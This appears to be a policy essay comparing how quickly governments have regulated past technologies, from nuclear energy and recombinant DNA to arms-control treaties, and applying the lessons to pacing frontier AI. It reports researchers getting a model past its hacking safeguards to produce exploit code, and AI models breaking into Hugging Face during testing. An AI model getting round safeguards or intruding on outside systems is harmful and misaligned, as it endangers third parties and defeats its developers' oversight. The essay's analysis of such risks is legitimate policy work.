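Congress spent most of that year deciding who should control atomic energy, since hardly anyone thought it should go uncontrolled. The government already owned the factories and the uranium, so no company stood to lose a business. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* acknowledges that the effect of civilian uses on society "cannot now be determined". The Act is a useful precedent for legislating before the evidence is complete, but private companies own frontier AI and would have far more to lose.

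Most of the delay in regulating powered flight came before anyone seriously tried. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and a crash killed a passenger in 1908, but few people flew and most of them knew the danger. In the 1920s companies began to see a business in flying. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, those with commercial interests in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards.

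President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation in 1925, while a committee of the House of Representatives ran its own inquiry. The two reached similar conclusions, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act within months of their reports, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. The act provided for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents.

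The 22-year lag is therefore weak evidence of how fast Congress could have acted. The case is also a limited guide to what happens when an industry asks for regulation. Airlines wanted safety rules because safer flying would attract passengers. AI companies may want testing rules for a similar reason, but a limit on the pace of development would delay the products they hope to sell.

### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

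The closest precedent for pacing is probably recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together genes from different organisms. In 1973 researchers put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that such work might create new diseases. On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to suspend certain experiments until they could assess the risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that all researchers observed the moratorium.

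In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned their advice into detailed guidelines. It issued them on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference, and they took effect that day (NIH, 1976). The riskiest permitted work required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out.

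So scientists paused, and the government replaced the pause with rules, within about three years of the first experiments and before anyone was hurt. This happened mainly because NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding. Researchers also had little commercial reason to hurry, because the first company built around the technique, Genentech, was two months old when the guidelines appeared. Frontier AI companies raise their own money and already compete for customers, so no single funder could hold them to a moratorium.

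Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, but none became law. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines because he could revise them more easily than regulations. From December 1978, NIH gave at least 30 days' notice of a proposed change, an advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director decided (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). NIH lowered containment requirements twice in 1980 and exempted most common experiments in July 1981.

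This is a good model for revising limits on AI, although NIH was mostly relaxing its rules. A host that needed to tighten its limits every few months would meet more resistance.

Local government also acted faster than Congress. Harvard University was planning a special laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held two public hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). In February 1977 it adopted a permanent ordinance, which *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) calls the first in the nation.

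*CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists at Asilomar considered only the risks they understood best and kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. It adds that many American scientists later used self-regulation to avoid legislation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The same complaint would apply to a pacing agreement that AI companies wrote for themselves.

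It is also unclear how much the lack of accidents was due to the process and how much to luck. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that nobody could reliably estimate the danger when the work resumed.

### Gene-edited babies and social media

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. China's science ministry ordered him to stop work about three days later, and in December 2019 a court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally. The legislature made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime on 26 December 2020, 25 months after the announcement.

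China's health ministry prohibited this use of gene editing in 2003, fifteen years before the twins were born. By the first measure, then, the government acted before the technology worked. But the 2003 rule carried no criminal penalty of its own and did not stop He Jiankui. A pacing rule without inspections or penalties could fail in the same way.

He was easy for regulators to act against because he had no industry behind him and scientists around the world condemned his work. Social media companies were much harder to regulate. Facebook launched in February 2004. Germany passed a law in 2017 that made large networks remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours. Britain's broader Online Safety Act, which also covers content harmful to children, followed in October 2023.

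The harms of social media, including bullying, addiction and false information, spread gradually and had no obvious starting date. Researchers still disagree about how far it affects teenagers' mental health. By the time governments were ready to act, the companies had billions of users and could afford extensive lobbying. In 1996, before the major social media companies existed, the US Congress had also protected websites from most lawsuits over users' posts.

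*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists social media among the risks that are hard to control because the harm depends so much on how people use it. According to the paper, control is easier when the risk comes from a few facilities run by competent organisations, as with nuclear power. Frontier AI's harms also depend partly on what millions of users do, but a few companies train the models in large data centres, so training is a better place to apply a limit than use.

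### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem that social media later illustrated. Early in a technology's development, a government could still steer it but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

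Pacing is partly an attempt to escape this dilemma. If models improve half as fast, researchers have twice as long to study each generation before the next arrives. But AI companies still become more entrenched while the limits hold, because other businesses keep building their work around existing models and the AI companies keep gaining money and political influence. A government that used the extra time only for research could learn more but become less able to act on what it learned.

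Collingridge advised choosing technologies that society can correct cheaply. He distrusted projects with large units, long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because people are reluctant to abandon them. AI data centres have most of these features, but a company that must stop training a model can use the same chips to serve customers, so it would lose much less than the owner of a nuclear plant that had to close. The AI Futures Project's proposals rely on this flexibility.

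He also thought that competition between companies or countries makes a technology harder to control, because the rivals concentrate on improving it and stop considering alternatives. This fits the AI race well.

The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks well since the 1970s, often because the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. By that reasoning, governments should find it easier to regulate the risk of AI being used for hacking, which they already understand, than the risk of losing control of a self-improving system, which has no precedent.

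### What it means for law to lag

People often describe law as losing a race with technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, considers this metaphor too loose and identifies four separate problems, all of which AI has raised:

- A new activity may need a law of its own, such as a waiting period between generations of AI models.
- Courts may be unsure how existing law applies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, will test whether losing control of AI agents is a public nuisance.
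- Existing rules may cover too much or too little. Antitrust law, for example, may prohibit a joint slowdown for safety.
- A rule may outlive the assumption behind it. A limit of 10^26 operations will catch fewer dangerous models as better algorithms reduce the computing they need.

These problems take different amounts of time to solve. California could correct SB 53's definition of an incident with a short amendment, but building an agency that can verify how companies use their compute would take much longer. Many new products raise no legal problem, and general laws cover much of what people do with the rest. Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or an advanced device.

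*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, found that most expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade, although one objected that it is "not universally true" that regulation lags.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, worries more about governments acting too quickly. He argues that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have greeted new technologies with wonder, then feared them, then passed laws that protect established companies and soon become outdated. The recombinant DNA guidelines partly support him, since NIH concluded by 1978 that they were unnecessarily strict. But NIH relaxed them two and a half years after issuing them. Acting early is less risky when officials can easily change the rule.

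### Emergency speed in 2008 and 2020

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, under an emergency power dating from 1932. The Treasury also asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices fell by about 7% that day. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy.

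Treasury staff had already written a contingency plan in April, called "Break the Glass", which included buying bad assets. But the Dodd-Frank Act, which set lasting rules to make banks safer, did not become law until July 2010. In the same crisis, the government took one day to use an existing power, 18 days to authorise new spending and 22 months to rewrite the rules.

An existing regulator can issue a narrow rule sooner. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published new rules on 10 June covering the shares of several hundred large companies. If the price of any of these shares moved at least 10% within five minutes, exchanges had to halt trading in it for five minutes. The SEC began with a six-month trial so that it could adjust the rules. These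 rules resemble the "if-then" pacing that the Institute for Progress recommends.

The first measures against Covid-19 were slower, although governments had prepared for pandemics for years. Health officials in Wuhan publicly reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. China closed off the city after 23 days, and the United States announced a ban after 31 days on most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. The White House did not advise Americans to avoid gatherings until 16 March, eleven weeks after the report.

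Two existing agencies caused part of the American delay. Early tests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and until 29 February the FDA generally required other laboratories to get its authorisation before using their own tests. Officials therefore had a poor idea of how far the virus had spread. If infections double every three days, they grow 16-fold during a 12-day delay.

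Governments can evidently lend money, close borders or halt trading within days or weeks if someone already has the power and can see the need. A president with clear authority over domestic AI training could probably stop it as quickly. Pacing it is harder to set up quickly because it needs inspectors, agreed measurements and a way to adjust the limits.

### Whether governments need a disaster first

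The three lasting US laws in the table that took a year or less all followed deaths or injuries, but officials or legislators had begun drafting all three beforehand. A disaster may therefore speed up a law without being enough to produce one. The table seems to support a version of what researchers often conclude from such cases, that governments legislate only after harm. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it "a commonplace assertion" that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals.

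With leaded petrol, a disaster had little lasting effect. American companies began selling it in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive, and newspapers covered their deaths widely. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925, but resumed them the next year after a federal panel found no good grounds for a ban. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, was the leading authority on lead for decades. Genus and Stirling cite him as an example of an expert who dominated a field and whose findings led to an erroneous safety threshold. The federal government first ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, 49 years after the deaths.

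Governments have also acted quickly when no one had been harmed. On 15 November 2001, a British court ruled that the country's law on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos. Nineteen days later, Parliament banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman, although nobody had cloned a human being. Britain already regulated embryo research, and no industry wanted to defend human cloning. California's SB 53 also became law without an AI catastrophe, though it required little of AI companies.

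Harm is therefore neither necessary for a fast law nor enough to guarantee one. Organised opposition seems to matter at least as much. Opposition to banning cloning was weak, so governments could act before anyone was hurt, whereas the petrol industry delayed federal limits for decades. A law that slowed the leading AI companies would probably face strong opposition, so its supporters may need a disaster to get it passed more than supporters of a cloning ban did.

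These cases are also a biased sample, because historians remember disasters that changed the law better than those that did not. If 20 disasters occur and five lead to a law within a year, someone who studies only those five laws will find that each followed a disaster and may conclude that disasters reliably produce laws, although 15 of the 20 did not. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, found little systematic data on the subject. It roughly estimated lags of about 30 years for computer hacking and more than five for high-frequency trading, much longer than those in the famous drug cases.

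The record also leaves out any disaster so large that no government survived to respond, which is the kind some advocates of pacing fear. Even for smaller harms, the comparison is uneven because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, past response times are observed, while the time available for AI is a conjecture. An eight-month response would be fast enough if dangerous capabilities were two years away, but not if they were six months away.

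## How fast Washington has acted on frontier AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next four years, two presidents signed orders on frontier AI and the Commerce Department forced one company to withdraw its best models, but Congress passed no law regulating frontier developers. The executive branch and Congress have moved at such different speeds that a single response time for Washington would be misleading.

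### The executive branch since 2022

President Biden signed the first major order on frontier AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, and it lasted 448 days. It required developers to report their largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes.

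The table lists the main steps and what had become of each by December 2026.

| Date | Executive action | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI safety | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government testing before release | Continued under Trump, with three more companies from May 2026 |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan | Created no duties for developers |
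| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a federal AI law | Congress did not pass one |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on advanced AI and security | Agencies wrote a voluntary framework and kept it secret |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce lifted them after 18 days |
| 26 June 2026 | Restricted release of GPT-5.6 | General release 13 days later |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary |

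The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), which shaped policy in Trump's first year, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to look for rules that hindered AI and repeal or revise them. But it also gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, work that included evaluating Chinese models and holding regular meetings where agencies could compare test methods.

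Testing before release is the only one of these policies that has survived a change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to it under Biden. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted similar reviews through CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The policy probably survived because it is voluntary and requires little of anyone.

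Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's approach in April 2026 by showing how well AI could find flaws in software. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Tom's Hardware reported that in May Trump had walked away from a draft that allowed 90 days. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

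### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing that order, the administration forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

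Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

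Commerce had required an export licence, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The legal basis was open to question. The department's older guidance generally treated customers who used software remotely as receiving a service, not an export, and in January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. But the 2018 export control act shields most such decisions from ordinary court review, and Anthropic complied the same day, so no court has decided whether the department had the power to require the licence.

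Anthropic objected strongly to the government's reasons. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards themselves and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the government had a weak case for withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

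Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

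Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No published standard set out the criteria for that approval. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, still faced the risk that the government could turn off its models at will.

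### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

Before the restrictions on Anthropic had ended, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. Officials thought the model had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, according to Nolan.

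OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected a broader staggered release. On 26 June it gave only about 20 companies access to the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, after what Sam Altman called "many changes". OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

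The government had used no formal legal power against OpenAI. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was up to the companies. This was probably true in law, since Commerce had put a licence requirement on Anthropic but not on OpenAI. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best model, and would hardly have treated the request as optional.

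These reviews did little to reduce the risks that pacing is meant to address. On 21 July, two weeks after OpenAI announced that it could release GPT-5.6 widely, the company disclosed that Sol was one of the two models that had broken into Hugging Face. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Officials had been checking what customers might do with a model, but the intrusion happened during OpenAI's own testing. A review before release could also miss automated AI research, as the EU's AI Act could, because that research takes place inside companies.

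### A framework on time but out of sight

The June order promised a more regular process, and its 60-day deadline fell on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, the White House said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Keeping the test secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold, but that doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they have or how a company can appeal.

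More than ten companies reviewed the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials told the companies it would not cover models with openly released weights for now. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been complete. Responsibility was spread among the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the framework a system of soft compliance, because a company can't really refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

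Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask for its criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Such secrecy would be a serious defect in a pacing agreement, because rival companies and the Chinese government could not be confident that American developers were keeping to an unpublished limit.

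### The accord and the FTC inquiry

Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, 63 days after the employees published their letter on 28 July. This is quick for a government, but the employees had asked for tools to pace automated AI research and the accord contains none, so 63 days is only the time Washington took to respond at all.

The letter was only one source of pressure. The signing came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure and five weeks before the midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks treated the work as finished.

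The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted more slowly. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry begun in the summer. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. This was a change from July 2025, when the action plan required officials to review the FTC's earlier investigations for theories of liability that might burden AI.

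An FTC case could produce a lasting rule for a single company, because the commission's settlements commonly last 20 years. Settlements also take time to reach. In July 2019, for example, the FTC announced one with Facebook over its handling of user data, 16 months after confirming the investigation. The commission's main power is over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could perhaps act if a company publicly promised a waiting period and secretly ignored it. It would first have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and it couldn't require a waiting period just because AI was moving too fast.

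### Bills in Congress

As early as May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Senate leaders then held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and campaigners, and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. The bills that followed differed in how much control they would have given the government.

| Bill | Main provision for frontier AI | How far it got |
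|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, April 2024 | Give the federal testing office a basis in law | A Senate committee approved it, but it expired |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Review safeguards before a model's deployment | Introduced two weeks before it expired |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Make developers submit advanced models to federal testing | Introduced |
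| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | Report internal models that could speed up AI research | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Audits for large developers, limits on state laws | Published as a draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports | Introduced with support from both parties |

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes websites remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. It took about eleven months from introduction to signature. The harm was familiar, hardly anyone defended it, and the law required little of AI developers.

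The White House also failed to get the law it wanted. In March 2026 it published a four-page plan and said it hoped to turn the plan into legislation "in the coming months", according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026). The plan would have overridden state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Disagreement over restricting the states seems to have been the main obstacle, since House Democrats quickly rejected the draft Great American AI Act, which would also have restricted the states.

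On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The immediate change will be in oversight. Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing, and they can subpoena documents. In August five senators asked for the White House's criteria and could do little when it refused to publish them. Next year their party's committees can demand the criteria.

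Passing a law will remain hard even without a veto, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The annual defence bill is probably the best vehicle, because Congress reliably passes it and presidents are reluctant to block it. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. But the bill usually passes in December, so if the new Congress added a testing or reporting duty to its first defence bill, the duty would become law around December 2027, about five years after ChatGPT's release.

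### Amodei's argument about speed

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought the government's first steps were already at least a year behind the technology. By his account, models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and by June 2026 they wrote most of the major AI companies' code. Congress passed no frontier AI law in that time, which supports his point about how slowly it acts.

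Part of his explanation is that nobody knew what to legislate. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic suspected that AI might eventually escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't say how best to test for either. A detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping that companies' disclosures would help legislators write better rules later.

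By June 2026 Amodei thought that moment had come. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. Outside testers would have to check models above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's complaint about the Fable directive follows the same reasoning. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a statute to set out how.

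Congress can act quickly, as it did in 2024 when it introduced and passed the TikTok law in 50 days. But that dispute was already more than three years old, since Trump had first tried to force a sale of the app in August 2020, and the law's target was foreign. Frontier AI companies are American, and the two parties don't agree on what to do about them. Political disagreement probably explains more of the delay than procedure does.

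Amodei's proposals are good evidence of the mismatch. In June he wrote that stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but that policymakers shouldn't get ahead of the dangers already emerging. By the end of November he had decided his June proposal was not enough and was asking for a speed limit on AI that builds its successors. If Congress had acted on the June proposal as fast as it did on the Take It Down Act, the proposal would have become law in about May 2027, roughly six months later.

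### Quick restrictions and lasting rules

Washington can evidently restrict a model within days. It acted on Fable three days after its release, and on GPT-5.6 before its release. But it could move that fast largely because both companies cooperated and neither had released its model's weights. The directive would have left Fable available to most Americans if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality.

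Case-by-case decisions would also be hard to sustain. If seven developers each released a frontier model every two months and each review took 18 days, as Fable's did, the government would have 42 reviews a year, totaling 756 days, with about two under way at any time. CAISI could perhaps manage that with more staff. On top of these reviews, a pacing rule would require it to continuously monitor training and internal research at all seven companies.

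Washington's record on lasting rules is much worse. Neither Biden's reporting requirement nor his export rule on model weights lasted four months into Trump's second term. The June 2026 order depends on voluntary cooperation, and any president can revoke it. This is partly by choice. The current administration considers binding limits harmful, so its record doesn't show how quickly it could write them. But in four years, under both parties, Congress has not passed binding limits or even the law the White House asked for in March.

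## How long agreements on dangerous technologies have taken

Limits that also bind Chinese developers require an international agreement, which governments must negotiate and then ratify. Nine earlier attempts to control dangerous technologies give some idea of how long this takes. The table shows when people recognised each problem, when formal talks opened, when countries signed a text and when it took legal effect.

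| Attempt | Problem recognised | Talks opened | Text signed | In force | Talks to signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | December 1920 | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | 12 weeks |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | August 1945 | June 1946 | Never | Never | Failed within months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 months |
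| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1959 | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 34 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1925 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 33 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | June 1974 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months |
| Landmine ban | 1992 | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 14 months |
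| UN ban on human cloning | February 1997 | February 2002 | Never | Never | Abandoned after 33 months |

For the seven attempts that produced a treaty, the median time was 33 months from talks to signing and 18 months from signing to legal force. Each took at least 21 months in total.

The first two dates in each row involve some judgement. For example, the Montreal Protocol would have taken more than five years instead of nine months if counted from 1982, when UN talks on the ozone layer began. The short intervals mostly cover the last stage of a much longer process.

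### Two American offers

The United States hosted the fastest of these negotiations. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger battleships while under pressure at home to spend less. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes prepared a detailed plan and kept it secret until the conference opened. He also put Senator Henry Cabot Lodge on the American delegation so that Lodge would not obstruct this treaty as he had President Wilson's, according to Dickinson College (2020).

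The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes how Hughes offered on the first day to scrap 15 large American warships that were under construction or newly launched. Twelve weeks later, five countries signed a treaty that allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

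The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers or submarines, so the navies competed in those instead. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Even so, the treaty held back battleship building for well over a decade, far longer than the extra year or two that Dario Amodei wants for AI.

The Washington Naval Conference is the best precedent for Washington as host, because the United States was the country most able to win the naval arms race and it offered cuts first. But taxpayers were paying for the battleships, so every government that took part saved money by agreeing. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and a slowdown would reduce governments' tax revenue.

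The United States made a second offer in 1946, this time with the UN as host. Bernard Baruch, the US negotiator, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0 in December, but the Soviet Union abstained, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

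Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and give up its own bomb project. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* concludes that neither side showed any inclination to change its position, and quotes a Soviet diplomat who wanted no outside "interference or control". A better draft would probably not have persuaded the Soviet Union. Still, an American proposal today would have much the same defect if it required Chinese labs to open up first while American labs kept their lead.

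### The test ban

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban the next year, but as part of a disarmament plan that *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes as largely propaganda. Serious talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958.

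The three countries soon disagreed about inspections. Other countries could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground one could look like an earthquake. An American participant interviewed by ADST (2016), a diplomatic oral history project, recalled that the United States would not accept any plan without on-site inspection. The Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, inspectors might also have discovered that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

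In September 1961, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, a step that would need no inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and that October the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war.

In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year, but Washington wanted more. On 2 July 1963 he said he would now accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, met him in Moscow on 15 July. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the American and British negotiators said they would settle for the narrower ban. The negotiators initialled the treaty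 on 25 July. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

Leaving underground tests out of the ban made the quick deal possible, but that compromise had been available for 22 months. Both leaders had since come to want an agreement. The missile crisis had frightened them, and Harriman thought Khrushchev also hoped to isolate China, which opposed the ban. The ten days in Moscow therefore show how fast negotiators can write a treaty once leaders have decided they want one, but are a poor guide to how long leaders take to decide.

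Kennedy won the US military chiefs' support for the compromise by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three more decades. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop either country from developing new weapons. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if it limited only what outsiders can easily see, such as very large training runs, and did not limit automated research inside the companies.

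The pause during the talks may be a more useful precedent than the treaty. All three countries stopped testing soon after negotiations opened, and none carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years. The United States and China could likewise adopt a temporary waiting period while they negotiate a permanent one. But either side can end an informal pause at will, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, when it conducted 31 tests in three months.

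### Three treaties from one committee

Diplomats negotiated the next three treaties in Geneva, in a standing disarmament committee whose name and membership changed over the years. For the first two of these, the American and Soviet representatives co-chaired the committee and drafted the final texts together.

Ireland, a small country, began the work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, secured UN resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1959, 1960 and 1961, as the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* recounts. The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965, but the Soviet Union objected to American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. The United States gave up those plans in late 1966, which allowed the two countries to present identical drafts in 1967.

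The biological and chemical weapons treaties make a good comparison because they began as a single subject. In the late 1960s Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons, the harder problem, for later. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed splitting the subject until 30 March 1971, and then agreed a text on biological weapons with the United States in about four months. According to the U.S. State Department, the responsible Senate committee then held up the treaty over a separate dispute about herbicides and riot-control agents. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974, 28 months after receiving it.

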